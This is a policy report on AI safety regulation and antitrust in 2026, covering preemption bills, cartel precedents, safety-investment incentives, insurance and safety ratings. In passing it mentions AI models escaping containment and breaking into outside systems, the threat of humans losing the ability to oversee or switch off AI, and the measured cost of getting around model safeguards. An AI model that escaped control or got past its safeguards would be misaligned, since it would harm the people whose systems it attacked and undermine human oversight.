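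Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the July version of FRONTIER on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. He also suggests that Anthropic wants the court procedure as protection from the executive branch, which he says has targeted the company. This fear is reasonable, because a government that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. But a bill could deal with this by letting the government block a model at once and requiring a court to review the decision within days.

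The draft also weakens one answer to accusations of regulatory capture, that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block even Anthropic's own releases. Officials could hardly ever use the draft's blocking power, so it would barely restrict the company. Anthropic says the draft represents the proposals it has made since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

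### Will Congress act?

Lawmakers' attitude to state laws has changed quickly. In June, Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, wrote a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The version they introduced in July, the original FRONTIER Act, would have created uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also have overridden state laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws.

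A series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems probably explains much of this change. But without the override, the industry loses one of its main reasons to support a federal law. Obernolte, who led the original bill, has not formally joined Trahan's new version.

None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help Trahan and Schiff. However, a new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

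### Regulation as a threat

Even a law that never passes can affect an industry, because companies often organise when they expect the government to act if they do not. William O. Douglas made this threat openly to the brokers. Writing the rules early also lets companies shape any later law. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's draft would similarly have fixed the terms of federal regulation before the states could pass stronger laws.

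The threat works only if the companies believe it. In September 2026 they had little reason to fear the White House, which had just let its own order stall. They now have more reason to take Congress seriously. This may be why the task force added deadlines to the accord within weeks of the midterm elections, although it may have planned to do so anyway.

An agreement can also remove the threat that produced it, as the electric utilities' voluntary plan for coal ash did. The accord could do the same. Amodei called it only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If officials agree with Sacks, the companies will have less reason to do what they promised.

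### When governments disagree

Fligstein and McAdam describe the state as a collection of competing fields, which fits American AI policy well. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to protect developers from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly regime of varying state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Less than a year later, the same administration was asking companies for internal controls and outside audits. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance has to guess which policy will last.

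Different reporting deadlines are a smaller problem. A company whose model broke into a hospital's computers might have to report the incident to California, New York and Brussels on three different schedules. If it met the shortest deadline everywhere, the strictest government would set a common standard without any negotiation. Further California proposals from November 2026 and Australia's plan for mandatory standards could raise that standard again if they become law.

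Disagreements about what a company may release are harder to resolve this way, because the company can leave the market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model does little to protect Europeans from the most serious risks, since a model that escapes its developer's control in California can attack a computer in Paris even if it isn't sold there.

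Developers could try to agree on one set of practices for every country, if competition law allows it. But any rule they agree on lasts only until one of these governments forbids it or requires something stricter. The companies planning SAFA would have to write standards in early 2027 while Congress considers new bills, the Justice Department opposes state laws and the EU uses its new power to fine.

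## May rival developers lawfully agree on safety rules?

American AI developers may lawfully share safety information and agree on common tests, as long as they do not use the arrangement to restrain one another's business or shut out competitors. Agreements to delay releases or limit training are the most likely to relieve the competitive pressure on developers, but they are also the most likely to be illegal, because a court could treat them as a cartel that restricts supply, whatever their purpose.

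### What competitors may not agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts distinguish between two groups of agreements. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

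A company that acts alone does not break Section 1, because it has made no agreement, so Anthropic's decision to delay its own training by six weeks raises little concern. But an agreement does not have to be explicit. Elbert Gary thought only an exchange of promises was illegal, and U.S. Steel won its case in 1920. The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema manager had sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that it was enough for an agreement that each distributor knew the plan involved joint action and took part. If an AI executive publicly invited rivals to slow down and they did, a court might see the situation as similar.

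A safety purpose does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already chosen competition, and the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether low bids made bridges less safe.

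AI developers could therefore prove that racing is dangerous and still lose in court. They would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition, for example because common tests let customers compare products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient if the agreement addressed catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. He adds that a company's lawyers may not want to spend years finding out, since successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

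### How a safety standard can exclude a competitor

Courts usually accept common product standards, but companies can misuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the standard was an electrical code published by the National Fire Protection Association, which many state and local governments copied into law. The code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires. Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, asked the association to allow that too. Steel producers, who said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, recruited about 230 new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against the change. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

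The steel producers had followed the association's rules. They argued that the law protected them because they were in effect petitioning the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed and left them liable to Indian Head. It said that courts tolerate private standards because they expect experts to judge products on their merits, under procedures that stop companies with a financial interest from biasing the result.

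SAFA's founders could face a similar claim if they voted for a rule that open-weight models cannot meet, since they would be excluding a competing type of product. Even if they were right that such models are dangerous, their legal position would be much stronger if independent experts made the decision and published their reasons, and if the excluded developer could appeal.

### Two agreements that held back cleaner cars

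In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they shared their patents without charge, agreed not to advertise any advantage in reducing pollution, and planned to introduce new devices on the same date. In 1964 the companies said they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. California then approved devices from four independent suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

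The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt. They agreed to stop restraining one another's work on pollution controls, stop exchanging confidential research on them, and license their existing patents to anyone without charge.

The European Commission's 2021 case concerned Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, whose diesel cars used a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas. Using more of it makes the exhaust cleaner, but the car needs a larger AdBlue tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and told one another how much fluid they expected their cars to use. Each could then be fairly sure that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing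 because it had revealed the cartel.

This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. But it accepted the companies' joint work on a standard filler neck and on quality standards for the fluid.

The two cases imply that developers face much less legal risk in agreeing on a minimum safety standard than in agreeing on a cap. A rule that every member must run at least certain tests lets each of them run more. A rule that nobody will do more than the standard requires would resemble the German agreement. A cap could also take less obvious forms, such as a common date before which no member introduces a new safeguard, or a promise not to advertise better protection.

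Even a genuine minimum standard could become a cap if members told one another how far they planned to exceed it. They can reduce this risk by giving their plans to an independent auditor who keeps them confidential. SAFA's rules could also state that members may exceed its standards and use that to compete.

A joint delay of AI models has a better purpose than either car agreement, because it would hold back a hazard, whereas the carmakers held back protection. But all three agreements restrict what customers can buy, and after the engineers' case a better purpose may not be enough to make the delay lawful.

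### Which AI agreements carry the most legal risk?

No court has ruled on any of the following agreements between AI developers, so the ranking is a judgement based on how courts have treated similar agreements.

| Agreement | Legal risk | What would change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Higher if the reports reveal prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common tests | Low | Higher if members may not run further tests |
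| Standards for auditors | Low to moderate | Higher if they exclude competent auditors or suit only the founders' models |
| Refusing to deal with non-members | High | Higher still if members control something that non-members need |
| Joint delay of releases | High | Lower if each company makes its own decision |
| Joint limit on training | Very high | Much lower if a law requires it |

Companies already do some of the low-risk work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

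SAFA could penalise non-members by having its members refuse to deal with them, but this would be legally risky. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that gas companies would not supply gas for its burner because a trade association had refused the burner its seal of approval. The association said it tested for safety, but the manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Google sells computing power to other AI developers, and an agreement to withhold it from companies that SAFA had not approved would look quite similar to the refusal alleged in that case.

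The legal risk of a joint delay depends on its design. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If companies are under public pressure to pause but each decides for itself, there is little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

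He also points out that the same features that make a pause effective would prove an illegal agreement. Without firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties, each developer will suspect the others of continuing to work. Gary's dinners had none of these and were easier to defend in court, but some of his guests soon undercut the announced prices.

A joint limit on training is riskier still because it could last indefinitely and apply to models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. It would also save the developers a great deal of money, which is why Fligstein's theory would expect them to want it and why a judge would be suspicious of their motives.

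### Ways to lower the risk

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits the antitrust liability of standards bodies. If such a body notifies the government of its work, courts must judge that work by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. To qualify, a body has to be open and balanced, work by consensus and offer a right of appeal. A SAFA run by three companies might not meet these conditions. Even if it did, the Act would protect only the SAFA itself, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still be liable for what they did through it. A related law gives similar protection to joint research, but Felstead notes that it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output.

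Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement and say whether it intends to challenge it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, gives advisory opinions. Advance review suits a stable plan such as SAFA's rules for auditors. It is less useful in an emergency because it often takes months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A favourable answer does not stop customers or state governments from suing.

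Government supervision offers stronger protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that brokers could not be sued under antitrust law for charging fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates and the SEC had used it. SAFA has no such supervisor, so it lacks both this legal defence and a check on its conduct. Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress went further and required developers to stop at a certain threshold, because they would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

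Informal encouragement from officials gives companies much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price said that officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. Trump's praise for the White House accord would therefore not protect companies that used the accord to agree on a slowdown. The accord's actual commitments, such as hiring auditors, carry little legal risk.

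The last option is a new exemption. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or jointly delay developing or releasing a model to address six kinds of risk. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious threats to infrastructure and a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or switch off AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. A court could still stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

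The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the FTC had announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but companies remained nervous until Congress acted. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps the 2015 law in force only until 11 December 2026. An AI agreement that relied on a temporary exemption could become illegal when the exemption expired.

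American legislation also gives no protection in Europe, where Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements but exempts some that promote technical progress. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) identified several possible conflicts between Article 101 and cooperation among AI developers, and suggested ways to reduce them.

### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Supporters of an exemption say that fear of the law already prevents useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear may deter even clearly beneficial work. Companies became less certain of the rules in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

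The best example concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security. Companies have an interest in blaming the law, though. Commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, according to the same article.

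The dispute became public in September 2026, when Amodei asked the government, in his essay on pacing, for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that customers would get less for their money as a result. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

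The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because a company can publicly support a proposal without committing to it. But Altman gave them more evidence five days after they sued, when he told the United Nations that OpenAI would slow down.

Officials were hostile to the request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for new regulations were seeking barriers to entry, and that if they wanted an antitrust exemption as well, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that this was his personal opinion. But Ferguson does not oppose all cooperation, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the guidelines. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request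 as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred regulation, and thought developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

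The critics are right about a broad exemption, which would let the largest developers decide together how fast to compete. The public could not easily tell a safety measure from a way to save money. The Schiff–Banks bill is much harder to abuse, because the companies would have to prove their motives. Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely, although the article's writers helped develop the proposal. The strict test might make the exemption unreliable for honest companies. A developer short of cash would save money by delaying a model, so it could struggle to convince a court that it had acted only for safety.

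Senators got a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill at one stage in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Without an exemption, SAFA can still begin with incident reports, common tests and standards for auditors, and ask the Justice Department to review its rules. It should not adopt joint delays or limits on training until Congress has authorised them.

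## Which rules could make safety investment a stable form of rivalry?

Competition law leaves developers free to agree on incident reports, common tests and standards for auditors. Whether they would keep to such rules depends on what they would gain by breaking them, and customers, insurers and investors currently do little to punish careless developers. The evidence best supports a legal minimum standard, outside examiners who work inside the companies, and penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. Developers could then compete on safety above the minimum, but setting that minimum high enough to matter is the hardest part.

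### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms share a market worth 10. They split it 5–5 if they treat safety alike, but if only one cuts safety, it releases its product sooner and takes 7. Taking proper care costs a firm 3. Each firm that cuts safety costs both firms an expected 2 each in accident losses, since an accident at one also damages the other's reputation. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

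| | B invests in safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests in safety** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both invest, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If both cut, each saves the cost of safety but bears both firms' accident losses, leaving 5 − 4 = 1. If only A cuts, it gets 7 − 2 = 5, while B gets 3 − 3 − 2 = −2.

A gains 3 by cutting safety investment, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 2 if B invests, and 1 instead of −2 if B cuts. B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both invested.

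A firm that cuts safety saves the 3 that safety costs and takes market share worth 2 from its rival, but its expected accident losses rise by 2, so it gains 3 + 2 − 2 = 3.

If a regulator catches a cutter with probability *p* and fines it *F*, the expected fine is *pF*, and cutting is unprofitable once *pF* exceeds the gain of 3. A fine of 12 is enough if the regulator catches more than 25 percent of cutters. But a firm with revenue of 7 may be unable to pay 12. If the regulator can collect only 6, it has to catch more than half of them. A fine below 3 doesn't deter cutting even if the regulator catches every cutter. California's fines for frontier developers are almost certainly too small to deter cutting even then.

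Customers can have the same effect as a fine. Suppose they can tell which firm is more careful, and they move an amount *m* of the market to it. A firm that cuts alone now gets 5 − *m*, and its careful rival gets *m* − 2. If *m* is above 3, investing is better for a firm whether its rival invests (it gets 2 instead of 5 − *m*) or cuts (it gets *m* − 2 instead of 1), so both firms invest.

That is a lot to expect of customers. Moving 2 would only cancel the cutter's advantage and restore the 5–5 split. To make care pay, customers have to give the careful firm more than 6 of the 10. Smaller shifts still help because they add to the expected fine, so cutting stops paying when *pF* + *m* exceeds 3. If customers move 1.5, the chance of detection only has to exceed 12.5 percent for a fine of 12 to deter cutting.

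### What the example leaves out

Most importantly, the example leaves out everyone except the two firms, so harm to outsiders could be 1 or 1,000 without changing any number in the table.

It can even reverse the firms' interests. In the example, they want a rule because each is better off by 1 when both invest than when both cut. If outsiders bore more of the harm, so that each firm that cut safety added a loss of only 1 to both firms, each would get 3 when both cut and still only 2 when both invested. The firms would have no reason to want a safety rule and might agree to hold safety down, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

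A rule can also be stable but useless. If the regulator required only a cheap test that every model passed, neither firm would cheat, but accidents would be as common as if both had cut back on safety.

The firms also compete only once, whereas developers release new models every few months. In a repeated game, each firm could invest in safety as long as its rival did, and cut its investment permanently if the rival cut first. A firm that cheated would then gain 3 immediately but lose 1 in every later round. This would deter a firm that values each round at least 75 percent as much as the one before. But the threat fails if rivals don't notice the cheating, or if a developer is about to run out of money or believes the next model will decide the race.

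### How seven rules compare

Each rule that companies and governments have proposed mainly affects one part of a firm's calculation about whether to cheat. Outside testing, incident reporting and auditors raise the chance of catching cheating, and public ratings let customers respond to it. Liability makes a firm that cheats bear more of the loss. Shared research makes safety cheaper, and limits on pace reduce how much of the market a firm can win by hurrying.

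| Rule | Can anyone see cheating? | Who pays when a firm cheats? | Do incumbents gain? | Can entrants comply? | Can it keep up with new models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Yes in finished models, rarely in training | The cheat, if failure blocks a release | Somewhat, since delay costs them less | Yes, if weaker models are exempt | Only with frequent new tests |
| Incident reporting | Only if a victim or employee speaks up | Mostly the victims | Little | Yes, cheaply | Yes |
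| Qualified auditors | Often, if they work inside the company | The cheat, if someone acts on the findings | Yes, if they set the qualifications | With difficulty | Yes, if auditors can change what they examine |
| Public ratings | Only in what companies publish or outsiders can test | The cheat, if customers care | Somewhat, since they can afford to document their work | Yes, though open models may score badly | Partly, since ratings follow releases |
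| Liability with pooled insurance | Usually only after an accident | The cheat, then the rest of the pool | Yes, since they can afford the premiums | Only if premiums depend on size | Yes, since it depends on harm |
| Shared safety research | Hardly, since firms can hold results back | The firms that contributed | Little | Yes, and they may benefit most | Yes, while funding lasts |
| Agreed limits on pace | Partly, through computing use | The firms that kept to the limit | Yes, since it protects their lead | Yes, but they may never catch up | Poorly, since methods keep improving |

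Events in 2026 suggest that outside testing before release is practical. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order its suspension within days. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted to assess its capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. The model launched publicly on 9 July. Both companies remained among the leading developers. But officials made these decisions case by case, so a developer could not know in advance what tests its rivals would have to pass.

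Tests of a finished model also come too late for accidents during training. Incident reports can cover these, and a start-up can file one as easily as Google can. But an honest company looks worse than one that hides its incidents, so the penalty for hiding an incident has to be much larger than the embarrassment of reporting it. Employees are often the only people who could expose a cover-up. The institute therefore grades companies on how well they protect whistleblowers, and it criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

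Auditors with an employee's access have the best chance of seeing a company cut corners before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic promised in September to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says it has since begun. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also called in his November essay for compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. A licence helps only if the auditor can report problems without risking its income. The institute now asks companies in its survey about their financial ties to each outside evaluator and whether the evaluator depends on them commercially. A regulator could go further by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers.

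Shared research lowers the cost of safety. If it cut that cost from 3 to 1 in the example, a firm would gain only 1 by cheating, and a fine of 12 would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 8 percent. But a company may know how to protect a model and still not do it. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested the safeguards of four leading models and found that other developers were already using defences against every weakness it discovered (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

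A limit on pace reduces the market share a firm can gain by hurrying. In the example, a firm that won no customers by cutting safety would still gain 3 − 2 = 1, so the limit would remove most of the temptation but not all. Adding research that brought the cost of safety below 2 would remove the rest without a fine.

This is also the hardest rule for developers to agree on by themselves, and a private agreement would probably be illegal. The institute found that company leaders' calls for a pause applied only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. The leaders did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. A limit also favours whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that the man proposing to slow the industry runs the company that is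 currently winning.

### Liability and insurance

Liability directly addresses the example's biggest omission, which is harm to outsiders. Suppose each firm that cuts safety causes them expected harm *h*. If the firm has to pay for all of this harm, it no longer gains by cutting safety once *h* exceeds 3, whatever customers do and even with no inspector.

A catastrophe could cost more than the company and its insurer could pay. A pool like the one nuclear plant owners share would cover some of the rest.

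Pooling weakens the incentive to be careful, however. If the two firms split every claim equally, a firm that cuts safety pays for only half of the harm it causes, and cutting becomes unprofitable only when *h* exceeds 6. The careful firm pays for the other half, which gives it a strong reason to inspect its rival. The nuclear arrangement keeps some of both incentives because each owner's insurance pays first. An AI pool should do the same, and developers that train larger models should contribute more so that the pool does not shut out small firms.

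Private insurers are unlikely to create such a pool unprompted, because many are moving away from covering AI. In August 2026, they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Other policies do not mention AI, so customers and insurers may dispute claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

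These policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, not the companies that train it, but they still show that insurers have not yet become private safety inspectors. An insurer that charged less for well-protected models would reward careful developers, whereas a blanket exclusion treats every model alike. Insurers' caution is understandable, since new models replace old ones before anyone has collected many years of claims, and one flaw could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a working insurance market, which Allen thinks would speed up the use of AI.

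The developers bear some of this risk directly. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus uncapped indemnities (promises to cover certain losses without a maximum) and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). If insurers will not cover business customers, those customers may demand more such promises. That would shift more of the loss to the developer, which is best able to prevent it, but would not help people who have no contract with the developer.

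Strangers have to rely on tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Amodei wants AI legislation to leave this liability intact, so that a company can still be sued even if it complies with a safety law. He also thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees on both points.

Amodei would hold a company responsible when it fails to take reasonable care. Courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that few judges understand. A published minimum standard would help them. FAR.AI has written one made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses, so a company that ignored them would find it hard to argue that they were impractical.

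### How a minimum standard can leave firms competing above it

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) found that a minimum standard can lead firms to exceed it, contrary to the worry that every developer will do only what it requires. In the paper's model, firms choose the quality of their products, pay development costs that rise with quality, and compete on price.

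On a quality scale from 0 to 10, a cheap seller might offer 2 and a better seller 8. Their products are so different that neither firm has to match the other's price. If a new law requires at least 5, the cheap seller moves up to 5, and the firms compete harder on price because their products are more similar. The better seller already met the standard, but it now has a reason to move to 9 to regain some of the difference. The gap is still smaller than before, so customers get better products and pay less for a given level of quality.

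For AI, this would mean that a developer known for good safeguards would have to improve them to stand out once every rival had decent ones. Ronnen found that a well-chosen standard makes society better off even if nobody outside the market benefits. He thought safety products do benefit outsiders, which strengthens the case for a standard.

The result depends on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) assumes that firms compete on quantity instead of price, and finds that a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. This assumption may suit AI developers at least as well as Ronnen's, because they have to reserve computing power long in advance, and Anthropic ran short of it in 2026.

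The economist Mario Pezzino extended the analysis to three firms that compete over quantity. He found that a standard raised average quality, which earlier work on price competition among more than two firms had not found. Total domestic welfare, which combines the gains and losses of firms and customers, still fell if all the firms were domestic, though the entry of foreign firms could reverse this. Such a loss might be acceptable for frontier AI, because the standard is meant to protect people other than the firms and their customers.

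All of these models leave out the difficulty customers have in judging quality, which matters a great deal for AI. A better seller gains by raising quality only if customers can see the improvement, and most customers cannot tell how carefully a developer trained its model. *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality* (Kranton, 2003) examines markets where buyers learn about quality only after they buy. A firm in such a market keeps its quality high because it earns a premium that it would lose if customers felt cheated. Fierce competition for customers can push prices down until the premium disappears, leaving the firm with nothing to lose by cheating. Kranton calls such competition potentially "ruinous" and argues that industry associations may sustain quality if they can limit entry, set standards and punish members who break them.

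Making safety visible is a better way to protect a premium in AI than limiting entry, because it lets a careful developer earn the premium without shutting anyone out. Limiting entry would let the founders of a standards body decide who may compete with them. Visible safety also makes compliance easier to check. Economists often assume compliance in their models of standards, but Blau and Mocan found in 2002 that about 20 percent of child care centres were breaking rules on matters such as group size.

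### What public ratings measure

Several organisations now publish ratings of AI safety, but they rate different things. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that called for a pause in 2023, rates companies. Its July 2026 index grades nine of them on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks, internal governance and plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts gave letter grades based on evidence collected up to 3 June. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

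| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Not rated | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for preventing the most extreme harms, such as losing control of a highly capable system. The industry scored lowest in this area.

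The index measures what a company discloses at least as much as how dangerous its models are. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot check companies' claims. It also could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough. A secretive company can therefore score badly even if it is careful. That may be unfair, but it gives companies a reason to disclose more.

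Some indicators reward a company for agreeing with the rater, such as whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators within each area. A small change in a grade therefore means little, but the gap between a C+ and an F is probably meaningful.

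Other ratings test the models themselves. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way around the safeguards meant to stop four models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold between the models. A model that is expensive to attack resisted the methods FAR.AI tried, but it may still be vulnerable to others.

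The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, including when a user tries common tricks (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Toward a safer future*). Counting both kinds of request is sensible, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. Another new tracker covers how models behave when acting on their own as agents. It shows large differences between models, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

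Customers can learn much more from these ratings together than from developers' own claims. A company choosing a model for its call centre could compare how easily each one misbehaves. But none of the ratings can show whether a developer skipped a security check during training or let an unfinished model run unrestricted on its internal network. An embedded evaluator could see this, and a rating that used evaluators' findings would be far more valuable than one based on published documents.

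### Do customers, investors and recruits reward safety?

A rating affects rivalry only if somebody acts on it, and it is unclear whether customers do. Anthropic has the best grade in the index and the highest revenue of the independent developers, but the three companies with the best grades also make the most capable models, so their success could come from capability alone. Mowshowitz thinks weaker models partly explain Anthropic's slower growth over the summer of 2026. If so, customers care more about capability than about safety grades, since Anthropic's grade was still the highest in the industry.

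Customers have good reasons to pay for safety that protects them. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data or delete its records, but it gains almost nothing from paying for safeguards that stop a stranger from building a weapon with the same model. Buyers do not always pay even for their own protection. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, about 2 percent of buyers took them.

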